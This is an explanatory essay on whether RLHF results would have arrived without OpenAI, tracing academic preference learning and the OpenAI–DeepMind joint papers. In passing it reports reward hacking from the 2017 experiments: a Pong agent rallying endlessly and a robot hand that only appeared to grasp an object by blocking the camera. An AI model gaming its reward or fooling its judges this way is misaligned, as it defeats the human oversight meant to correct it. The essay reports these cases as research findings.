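# Would OpenAI's alignment results have arrived without it? The evidence from DeepMind and academic research

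## Which OpenAI results are in question, and what does "without OpenAI" mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare samples of that behavior, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the system trains to earn high scores from that second model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a change from hand-written reward functions to learned models of preference. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT in late 2022 and is OpenAI's best-known contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

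OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its backers had committed a billion dollars, according to OpenAI (2015). DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and later merged with its other AI research group, Google Brain.

DeepMind researchers co-wrote the founding RLHF paper in 2017, and academics had worked on learning from preferences for years before that. Whether RLHF would have developed without OpenAI depends a good deal on which part of the method is in question, because other groups often had some of the parts but not the rest.

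### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program in training) observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after enough trial and error it heats the room when the room is cold. A person has to write down the reward but doesn't have to explain heating to the thermostat.

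A reward function for a thermostat takes one line, but for most useful tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of the task. Its approach assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

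The standard illustration is a simulated robot doing a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that about 900 human judgments, which took one person less than an hour, produced a more elegant flip than a reward function that researchers had spent two hours writing.

Demonstrations are an alternative, but they fail when people cannot perform the behavior themselves, such as controlling a many-jointed robot with a very non-human shape. A person could also give every reward in real time, but this would take too much human time for deep reinforcement learning (in which a deep neural network controls the agent), which can need thousands of hours of experience. RLHF instead trains a reward model on a small number of human judgments and uses it to score everything else. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its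 environment.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. A person looks at two samples of behavior and picks the better one. In 2017 the samples were video clips of one to two seconds, and the person could also declare a tie or decline to compare. With language models (programs that generate text by predicting what comes next) the samples are different answers to the same prompt.
2. Fit a reward model. A neural network learns to give each sample a score, so that the scores predict people's choices.
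3. Train against it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that it earns higher scores from the reward model.

The link between scores and choices in the second step is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the score of sample A and r(B) the score of sample B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

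Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e^2/(e^2 + e^1), or 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), which is about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 11 and 10 also give 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

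Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the higher-scored answer and 1.31 if they pick the other, so surprising choices move the scores more. The 2017 version also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

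If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, scoring each answer with a single number cannot represent all three preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a motive for methods based on game theory. The formula matters here mainly because it is old, so any group that wanted to learn from comparisons could use existing mathematics.

Much of the practical difficulty is in the third step. A reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and a system trained hard enough against it will exploit its errors. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) showed this with an agent playing the video game Pong after the human feedback had stopped too early. The agent had learned to knock the ball back and forth indefinitely, without winning or losing the point. The 2017 system therefore ran all three steps in parallel,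 with people judging new clips as the agent improved.

Language models needed a further safeguard. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model drifted from its starting point:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, ρ the original language model and π the one being trained. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from ρ. The penalty is zero for an answer that is as likely as before, and β for one that has become e times (about 2.7 times) more likely. Without a penalty like this, the model can start producing text that the reward model was never trained to score.

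*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added a first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers that people have written. Lambert treats this version, InstructGPT, as the canonical recipe.

### Four results

OpenAI has not claimed to have invented all of this. Its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls RLHF "an existing technique" and later says the company "helped pioneer" it. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that others had considered the basic approach, and they named scale as their main contribution. The achievement is easier to assess as four separate results, since each could have arrived by a different route and at a different time.

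1. The idea of learning a goal from comparisons: academic groups, 2011–2012.
2. Making the idea work with deep reinforcement learning: OpenAI and DeepMind together, June 2017.
3. Applying it to language models: OpenAI, September 2019.
4. A general assistant trained this way and put into use: OpenAI, 2022, with InstructGPT in January and ChatGPT on 30 November.

The idea itself was published before OpenAI existed, in papers that Christiano and colleagues cite, so there is no need to ask whether it would have arrived without OpenAI. It is unclear how much later the other three results would have come.

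The assistant's date is uncertain because the first deployed models were not trained exactly as published. InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API, its paid service for developers, on 27 January 2022, and the company described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. According to a footnote in the announcement, the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" training method from the published one. The difference may not have been trivial. Citing OpenAI's own index of its models, a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a retrospective by Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, wrote that text-davinci-002, a model in the same line, was trained by supervised fine-tuning on outputs that reviewers had rated highly, while its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

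That successor came out only days before ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) described as an RLHF model built with the same methods as InstructGPT. On a strict reading, the first public assistant that fully fits the description may date from November 2022 rather than January. The ten-month difference matters because DeepMind presented Sparrow, its own chatbot trained on human feedback, in between. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* compared the two chatbots when ChatGPT appeared.

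Each result builds on the ones before it, but a delay in one would not necessarily have delayed the next by as much. Christiano recalls building a prototype of RLHF for language models with his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford in mid-2017. It used an older type of neural network and did not look promising enough to scale up. The version that worked, two years later, started from GPT-2, a much stronger language model that OpenAI had since trained. This suggests that the lack of better language models was at least partly holding back the language result, and that publishing a 2017 paper a year late might have delayed it by less than a year.

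### What counts as a contribution

OpenAI's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if OpenAI had not existed. For a method that somebody would have found eventually, most of that difference is how much later the result would have arrived. Christiano sees RLHF this way. He wrote in the comments under the retrospective that "RLHF was definitely going to be done sooner or later" and that the value of doing it early was in getting started on the problems that come after it.

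Without OpenAI, a result might have arrived in a different form, not just later. Christiano thought it worthwhile to steer the field toward a clean and flexible method and away from hackier ones that offer no way to change the reward function. But he guessed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. A critic in the same discussion strongly disagreed, arguing that imitation alone would have made the system much harder to control, especially to keep from saying objectionable things. If Christiano is right about ChatGPT, the training method mattered little to the product's success, and a long delay to RLHF itself would not necessarily have delayed a popular assistant for long.

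A difference in form matters more if it lasts, and part of this one may not have. Lambert describes how, from late 2023, many developers adopted direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. But it solves the same optimization problem as RLHF, so it is little evidence of what the field would have built without RLHF to start from.

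Counterfactual contributions also do not add up to 100%. Another commenter on the retrospective gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each founder's contribution is the company's whole impact, so the two sum to twice that impact. The same applies to jointly written papers. Evidence that DeepMind would have produced the 2017 paper's results without OpenAI would greatly lower an estimate of OpenAI's contribution, but evidence that DeepMind was indispensable to the paper would not lower it at all.

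### Two versions of "without OpenAI"

If OpenAI had never existed, its researchers might have done the same work elsewhere, at Google, a university or another new laboratory. They might also not have done it at all, in which case the results would have had to come from other people.

The version in which they work elsewhere is fairly plausible, because these researchers often moved between laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, had been a research scientist at Google (Fortune, 2015). Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind and took over OpenAI's RLHF team in 2021, while Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger effort on language models, left for DeepMind. DeepMind's announcement lists Tom Brown, who also worked on the 2017 paper, at OpenAI, but the conference version by Christiano and colleagues lists him at Google Brain. Christiano first wrote about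 the approach in 2015, two years before starting full-time at OpenAI, so his interest did not come from the job.

Christiano's job at OpenAI did shape the work. In 2017 he considered using synthetic feedback, in which a program would replace the human judge. He credits Dario Amodei, his manager at the time, with the argument for going straight to real people. Under a different manager, he might have published a less persuasive paper.

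If the researchers work elsewhere, the organization disappears, along with its money, its engineering, its language models, and its decision to release an assistant to the public. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3. These models aren't alignment results themselves, but the alignment work used them, and a laboratory without OpenAI's models would have needed its own.

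If the researchers do not do the work at all, the loss is larger, especially for the earlier results, which depended on very few people. The 2019 paper on language models had eight authors, including all three people whom DeepMind's announcement had listed at OpenAI in 2017. The 2022 InstructGPT paper had twenty, so losing any one of them would probably have mattered less.

Much of the disagreement in the comments under Christiano's retrospective is about how much of this to remove. Christiano argued that RLHF would have come without the early safety-motivated work on it, and gave the example of John Schulman, a founding member of OpenAI whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano thought he would have done "this or something else equally good". The critic was unimpressed, because Schulman also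 cared about safety and was open to Christiano's arguments, and asked for examples of RLHF teams at organizations that Christiano's involvement had not influenced.

The critic's demand seems right for the question of OpenAI as a whole. Schulman's case has some force only if OpenAI's researchers would have done the work elsewhere, and even then, the turn to language models followed the success of a model that OpenAI had built.

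The version in which OpenAI's researchers work elsewhere is more realistic than the one in which they drop out, since capable people who lose one employer generally find another. It is also harder to find evidence about, because nobody can observe what Christiano would have done at Google. The record of DeepMind and the universities bears more directly on the version in which the researchers drop out. It also helps with the version in which they work elsewhere, because the delay should be no longer when they are working alongside everyone else.

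### Three tests for a parallel effort

Several groups did work that resembles OpenAI's, but resemblance alone is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. We can sort the cases by whether the work was independent, whether it reproduced the whole result, and when it came.

An effort can depend on OpenAI through its papers, its staff or its models. A team that began by reading the 2017 paper shows how quickly others could follow once they knew the method worked, but not that they would have tried it without that knowledge. The critic in the RLHF discussion set aside Anthropic, a rival laboratory with an early RLHF program, arguing that its staff were largely the same people. DeepMind's share of the 2017 paper doesn't count as independent either, because the paper was joint work with OpenAI, even if DeepMind's researchers could have done the work alone.

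The requirements for reproducing a result in full differ by result. The deep reinforcement learning result requires comparisons made by real people, a reward model that learns from those comparisons, and an agent that handles complex tasks without hand-coded descriptions of what to look for. The language result requires taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it with reinforcement learning against a reward model built on human judgments. An assistant has to handle a broad range of requests and be in use outside the laboratory. A partial match still counts as some evidence, and how much depends on how hard the missing piece was.

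If an independent group reached a whole result eight months after OpenAI, the delay without OpenAI would have been at most eight months. If the group got there first, there would have been no delay. The absence of later independent versions is weak evidence of a long delay, because other researchers had little reason to reinvent a method once OpenAI had published it. The most informative efforts are therefore those that came before each OpenAI publication or within a few months of it.

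Even those dates can mislead, because work may be published a year or more after it is done. Irving's team began fine-tuning language models in 2018 and published in September 2019, and InstructGPT models had been in beta on OpenAI's API for more than a year before they became the default. When two papers appear a few months apart, the order of publication does not show which group had the result first.

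## How close had academic researchers come by 2017?

By the start of 2017, academic researchers had built systems that learned a goal from comparisons and trained an agent to pursue it, but only on small problems and usually with a program instead of a person judging the comparisons. They had most of the parts needed to make this work with deep reinforcement learning, but no academic group had combined them, and it is unclear how soon one would have.

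### The idea before OpenAI

TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learned from a person's praise and criticism. According to *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), it fits a reward function to this feedback and spreads each judgment over the agent's last few actions, because people take a moment to react. TAMER had a learned reward model eight years before OpenAI and DeepMind's joint paper (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). But people gave it scores rather than comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues noted that TAMER's tasks were much simpler than theirs.

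Methods based on comparisons followed in 2011, when two European groups published them at the same conference. This suggests that the idea did not depend on either group.

A German group published *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) as a fuller version of its work from the year before. The paper argued that numerical rewards are often unavailable or arbitrary. In a medical problem, for example, somebody would have to put a number on a patient's death. The group's method tries each available action in a given situation, plays each attempt out to the end and learns to rank the actions. An important difference from RLHF is that it doesn't produce a reward function.

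The other group, in Paris, came closer. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarms of small robots. An expert can tell whether a swarm is behaving well, but can hardly write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do. Their method is recognizably the three-step procedure of RLHF. After the robot shows a behavior, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the system fits a scoring function to the rankings, and the robot searches for a behavior that scores higher. The cycle then repeats.

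The scoring function was much simpler than a neural network. The system sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters of similar moments, and described each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. If u is that list of fractions and w a list of weights, the score and the condition for fitting it are

$$J(u) = w \cdot u, \qquad w \cdot (u_{\text{better}} - u_{\text{worse}}) \ge 1 - \xi$$

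The preferred run should score at least one point more than the other, and the fitting procedure penalizes any shortfall, ξ. Suppose there are three clusters, which happen to match being near a wall, on open floor and close to the goal. One run spends 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of its time in them, and the preferred run spends 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With weights of −1, 0 and 4, the runs score −0.1 and 1.0, so the gap of 1.1 is large enough. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only the gap between scores matters.

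In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after showing 39 behaviors on average, compared with 140 without the learned scoring function. The preferences came from a fixed rule that favored whichever run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

The group's next paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), aimed to reduce the number of judgments further by having the system choose which behavior to show next according to how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. The group tested the system on two standard problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 judgments, which again came from a program rather than a person, it matched a rival method that began with an expert's demonstration.

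By 2014 the group's system also allowed for mistakes by the judge. It needed about two judgments to balance a pole on a cart, 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright and 30 to solve a grid of 25 squares. Akrour and colleagues also trained Nao, a small humanoid robot, on simple goals such as raising a hand. This took 10 judgments in a version with 13 possible states and 24 judgments in a version with 20 states.

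### Judging short clips

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University had the expert compare pairs of short clips instead of the whole runs used in the Paris method. Both clips in a pair began from the same state, and the researchers argued that an expert can assess such pairs more easily. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 time steps. The bicycle clips lasted 300, still only a few seconds of riding.

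Their system did not learn a general reward. It assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and preferred whichever clip looked more like it. If d(A) is the distance between clip A and what the target policy would have done, the predicted probability that the expert prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(B) - d(A)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ, which Wilson and colleagues set to 1, measures how noisy the answers are. If A is 2 units from the target and B is 3, the expert picks A about 84% of the time. From the answers, the system works out which target policies are plausible and adopts the most probable one it finds.

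The system learned all four of its test tasks, and choosing questions carefully sometimes helped a great deal. On the hill-climbing car task, it did as well with 50 well-chosen questions as with more than 500 random ones. But the judge was a program that knew the target policy and followed the same preference model the learner assumed. That made the test fairly easy, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work with people.

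### What the 2017 paper took from this work

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They noted that Akrour's tasks were either continuous with four degrees of freedom or small and discrete, so the reward could be linear in hand-coded features. Their own tasks included simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with no hand-engineered features.

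"Hand-coded" is somewhat unfair to the 2012 paper, whose features came from automatic clustering and, as Akrour and colleagues pointed out, required no knowledge of the task. It better describes the 2014 pole-balancing experiment, whose features were nine bell curves spread over the possible angles and speeds of the pole. Neither kind of feature would have scaled to the tasks of the joint paper, however. The Paris group had conceded in 2011 that the number of clusters grows exponentially as the readings become more complex, and an Atari screen has thousands of pixels.

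Combining Akrour's cycle with Wilson's short clips was a fairly natural step. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had suggested in 2011 and 2012 that an expert may like or dislike only part of a run. In 2014 they objected that Wilson's version required knowing which starting states would be interesting. The joint paper removed this requirement by comparing clips that began in different states, taken from whatever the agent happened to be doing.

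The shorter clips also reduced the human time needed for each comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time. Researchers who measured success by the number of questions would have noticed mainly the hundredfold increase.

### The closest match came from Darmstadt

In the joint paper, Christiano and colleagues say they based their method on Akrour's, but it more closely resembles a later one from the Technical University of Darmstadt. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) fitted a reward function to pairwise comparisons and used it inside a reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike earlier methods for continuous problems, theirs did not need a model of how the environment responds to actions. The paper appeared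 a couple of months after OpenAI was founded, too early to have been influenced by it. Christiano and colleagues cite the Darmstadt paper in a list of earlier work without discussing it.

The best evidence for the resemblance is *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), which sorts the field's algorithms by design. It lists the same kind of preference, way of generating behavior and timing of questions for the 2016 method and the joint paper's method. They are also the only two it lists with no special requirements, such as a known model of the environment or a policy of a particular form. Both collect new judgments after each round of policy training, rather than waiting for training to finish.

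They differ mainly in scale. Wirth's reward could be non-linear, but it used kernels, which score a new situation by its similarity to ones already seen. The survey acknowledges that this becomes computationally demanding and works poorly on high-dimensional problems. The table compares the methods discussed so far that most resemble the joint paper's.

| Work | What the judge compared | How the goal was represented | Typical tasks |
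|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | A whole run against the best so far | Weighted sum over clusters of sensor readings | Hill-climbing car, drug dosing |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Two short clips from the same state | Closeness to a hidden target policy | Pole balancing, bicycle |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Two whole runs | Non-linear reward using kernels | Small standard benchmarks |
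| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two clips of one to two seconds from any states | Deep neural network | Simulated robots, Atari games |

According to the survey, nearly all the methods had been tried only on toy problems, with preferences that a program derived from the true reward, and the best ones typically needed 5 to 40 preferences. The exceptions show that academics could work with real robots and people. One group taught a robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who might be sitting, walking or running. Another worked on 35 household tasks, such as moving a glass of water past a laptop, and had an expert score 2,100 movements to check the results. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag also trained a small physical robot from a human expert's preferences (*On-board Robot Interactive Training*, 2013).

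By 2017, academics had worked with real human judgments and nonlinear rewards, but they had not used a deep network to learn a reward from comparisons or tried a task as hard as an Atari game. Christiano and colleagues included pole balancing among their tests because its complexity was typical of earlier work.

### Human feedback reaches deep learning

Several academic projects from around the time of the joint paper show where the field was heading. Most grew out of TAMER's approach of training agents with human praise and criticism.

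*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH in January 2017, five months before the joint paper, which cites it. The researchers found that people's feedback depends on how well the agent is doing. A trainer may praise a mediocre action early on, when it is an improvement, and criticize the same action later. COACH therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior in that situation. The researchers used it to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, several behaviors, including navigation and following (*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, 2021).

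COACH is clearly independent of the joint paper, but it lacks a central part of RLHF, a reward model that can stand in for the trainer. The agent therefore learns only while somebody is giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues judged infeasible for Atari games.

In July 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presented *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* at a robotics conference. People compared pairs of trajectories of a simulated car, and the system designed each pair to be as informative as possible. This was fully preference learning, and the joint paper had come out only a month earlier, so it probably had little influence on this work. The Berkeley paper extended earlier academic work to a more realistic problem, but the reward was still a weighted sum of features the researchers had chosen, so the reward model was no more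 flexible than before.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell et al., September 2017) is the nearest academic counterpart to the joint paper's result. It replaced TAMER's simple reward model with a deep network and trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen. After fifteen minutes of human feedback, the agent outscored people. The paper meets the deep reinforcement learning result's requirements for real human judges, a learned neural model of their judgments and a task without hand-coded features. However, it lacks comparisons and covers only one game, while the joint paper covers seven games and eight simulated robotics tasks.

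Deep TAMER seems mostly independent in its idea, with some reliance on the industrial laboratories for tools. It came out three months after the joint paper, so its team could have known about that work, though three months is a short time to conceive and complete such a project. The method directly extends TAMER, and Stone worked on both. Deep TAMER's references include DeepMind's main papers on deep reinforcement learning and OpenAI's starter code for training agents.

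Other methods took longer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (February 2019) extended COACH to deep networks just over two years after the original, and tested it in Minecraft using raw pixels. A different method also called COACH, in which a teacher tells the agent to do more or less of something, got a deep-network version in October 2018. Until then, according to *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), researchers had validated this kind of correction only on problems with few dimensions.

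Within about twenty months after the joint paper was published, three separate lines of academic work on human feedback had adopted deep networks. The paper may have encouraged them, but each extended its own earlier method instead of adopting the paper's, and the general success of deep reinforcement learning would have been reason enough to use deep networks.

### What was missing

Money was probably not the obstacle, since a university group could have afforded the computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25, for a day on a rented machine with a single graphics processor. Five thousand human judgments took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. One run with human feedback on each of the seven games would therefore have cost a little over $400. This leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which surely cost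 far more.

The algorithms had also recently become available. For the simulated robots, the joint paper used trust region policy optimization, which researchers at Berkeley had published in 2015, and for Atari it used a method that DeepMind had published in 2016. Christiano and colleagues kept the usual settings for both, apart from one parameter that governs exploration, which suggests that they did not need a new reinforcement learning algorithm to make human feedback work. The five years between Akrour's and Wilson's 2012 papers and the joint paper therefore exaggerate how slow academics were, because suitable algorithms had existed for only one or two of those years.

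Academics had also built neural reward models. In 2016 Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley used deep networks to learn a reward from demonstrations, and the joint paper describes itself as part of the same trend. An academic who wanted to learn such a reward from comparisons would have needed to combine two published ideas.

Some difficult engineering remained. The joint paper trained several reward models at once and averaged their outputs, collected judgments throughout training, and had to handle a reward that changed as the agent learned. Training was less stable than with the true reward. A capable group with experience in deep reinforcement learning could probably have solved these problems, but preference-learning researchers mostly lacked that experience, and the people who had it were mostly working on problems where the reward was already known.

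We think motive was the larger obstacle. Academic researchers in preference learning treated human judgments as scarce, so they valued papers that solved known problems with fewer of them. Wirth's doctoral thesis, submitted in April 2017, was titled *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Even after the joint paper, Wirth and colleagues praised its method for scaling well but objected that it needed many preferences. They left open whether to scale up kernels or to make deep networks less demanding. Without the joint paper as an example, the Darmstadt group might well have stayed with kernels for some time.

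The same survey also contains some evidence for the other side. It recommends building on the recent successes of deep reinforcement learning to learn more complex policies, and it cites DeepMind's Atari papers for this rather than the joint paper. The survey was first submitted in December 2016, six months before the joint paper appeared, but it was revised in November 2017. The published version does not show when the recommendation was added, though an earlier draft would. If it was in the original submission, the field's leading researchers had already identified the missing step before the joint paper appeared.

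Our best guess is that academics were catching up with OpenAI, but faster on learning from human scores than on learning from human comparisons. Deep TAMER suggests that a way to train deep networks on human feedback would have arrived at about the same time without OpenAI. Before June 2017, academics had published the comparison-based method at small scale but had not published any attempt to use it at large scale.

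## What do the jointly written papers of 2017 and 2018 show about each laboratory?

OpenAI and DeepMind together published the first large-scale version of the method in June 2017 and a second joint paper in November 2018. The papers show that researchers at both laboratories could make human comparisons work with deep reinforcement learning. They are much weaker evidence about whether either laboratory would have tried it alone. OpenAI's researchers seem to have led the 2017 project, and DeepMind's the 2018 one. DeepMind could probably have done the first project by itself, but would probably have started later.

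### The 2017 experiments

The 2017 system trained the agent, collected human judgments and fitted the reward model at the same time. The reward model was usually an ensemble of three neural networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The ensemble supplied an average score and helped to choose which pairs of clips people compared. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, predicted the winner of each pair with all three networks, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

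They also tried to make sure the agent learned its task only from the feedback. Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over, and the agent could learn from this that falling is bad, so they removed these endings.

Most of the judges were contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

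On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one that could see the true reward. Answers from people were between half as useful and just as useful as answers from a program that knew the true reward. People did better than the program on one task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The results with human judges are somewhat less solid than they look, because each comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five, and because an author was the judge on two of the tasks.

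The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The 5,500 comparisons people made often worked about as well as 3,300 answers from a program. On Space Invaders and Breakout the agent improved but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even with a program as the judge. With human judges it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, however, human feedback beat the standard algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, but people rewarded any progress toward passing one. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues described the failures more bluntly than the paper did, writing that the system did not work at all on Q\*bert and Breakout.

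The researchers also taught three behaviors that no existing reward function described. One was the backflip. For the other two, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300. DeepMind's announcement suggests that a non-expert taught the backflip, but according to the paper, the authors gave the feedback for all three behaviors.

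Further experiments removed one part of the system at a time. The endless Pong rallies came from a version that collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so the agent later reached situations on which nobody had given feedback. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores, but on Atari neither was consistently better.

Continued feedback does not help if the judge is mistaken. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

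### Who brought what

Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI (Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) and three at DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders). The versions of the paper by Christiano and colleagues differ on Brown's affiliation. The first version, from 12 June 2017, and a 2023 revision list no employer for him. The conference version lists Google Brain, with a footnote saying that he did the work while at OpenAI, so there is no sign that Google Brain contributed to the project.

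Machine learning papers usually list the main contributor first and often the most senior researcher last. Christiano was first and Amodei last, which suggests that OpenAI led. But this order is only a convention, and the acknowledgments thank both laboratories for encouraging the collaboration without specifying who did what.

The tools also don't show whether either laboratory could have done the work without the other. The robotics tasks came with OpenAI Gym, a free toolkit for testing agents, and the seven Atari games were those DeepMind had used in a 2013 paper. Both laboratories had made these public before the project, so each could have used the other's without permission or help.

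Christiano's own account also points to OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says the project seemed worthwhile when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, two years after his first post on the subject. The paper came out on 12 June, less than six months after he arrived. His summary does not mention DeepMind, but we don't read much into this because he was describing his own involvement.

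He also recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. If so, few people were likely to start such a project in early 2017, even at laboratories that could easily afford it.

Amodei's argument for using real people instead of a program that imitates them probably mattered a good deal. Christiano's original plan would still have shown that a few thousand comparisons are enough to train an agent, because the program's answers worked at least as well as people's on most tasks. But a program can only make these comparisons for a task that already has a reward function, so the paper could not have included behaviors like the backflip, which were its main purpose. It also would not have shown whether ordinary people judge consistently enough.

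Leike gave DeepMind's side in a podcast interview released by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The interview came out in March 2018 but seems to date from some months earlier, since Leike called the joint paper recent. He said the collaboration with OpenAI had just started and follow-up work was under way. He described the paper as a small step in a direction that had not received much attention before.

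Leike later recalled that when he started the project, he thought they would probably fail to make the method work that well in the time they had. If that estimate was reasonable, the success of June 2017 was partly luck, and even the same six people might not have managed it on a second try. Failure would probably have delayed the idea rather than ended it, since his doubt was partly about the time available.

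### Did DeepMind have plans of its own?

The best evidence that DeepMind would have done this anyway is another of Leike's recollections. He thought that he, Christiano and Amodei had each independently concluded that this was the right approach, and had then started working together. He was head of alignment at OpenAI when he said this, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepMind's part. But the remark is brief and hedged, it describes events six years earlier, and researchers can decide that an approach is promising without starting a project on it.

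Some older evidence supports him. In 2016 Leike co-wrote a workshop paper on agents that incur a penalty each time they observe their rewards, a simple way to study learning from expensive feedback. Christiano and colleagues cite it when they discuss how to choose questions. Leike had spent about six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind, and the paper may date from that period, so it is better evidence of his interests than of DeepMind's plans.

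Jan Leike's move toward experiments with deep reinforcement learning does not seem to have depended on OpenAI. He had written his doctoral thesis on a theoretical model of a perfectly rational agent. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he explained that DeepMind's Atari results and its Go program, AlphaGo, had convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising. Theory had little to offer on such systems, but he could build and test prototypes right away.

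DeepMind also had relevant expertise outside its safety team. Two of its researchers, Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin, had co-written a 2016 paper on learning a reward function from scores, and both commented on drafts of the joint paper. With their help, a DeepMind team would have started with some knowledge of the subject.

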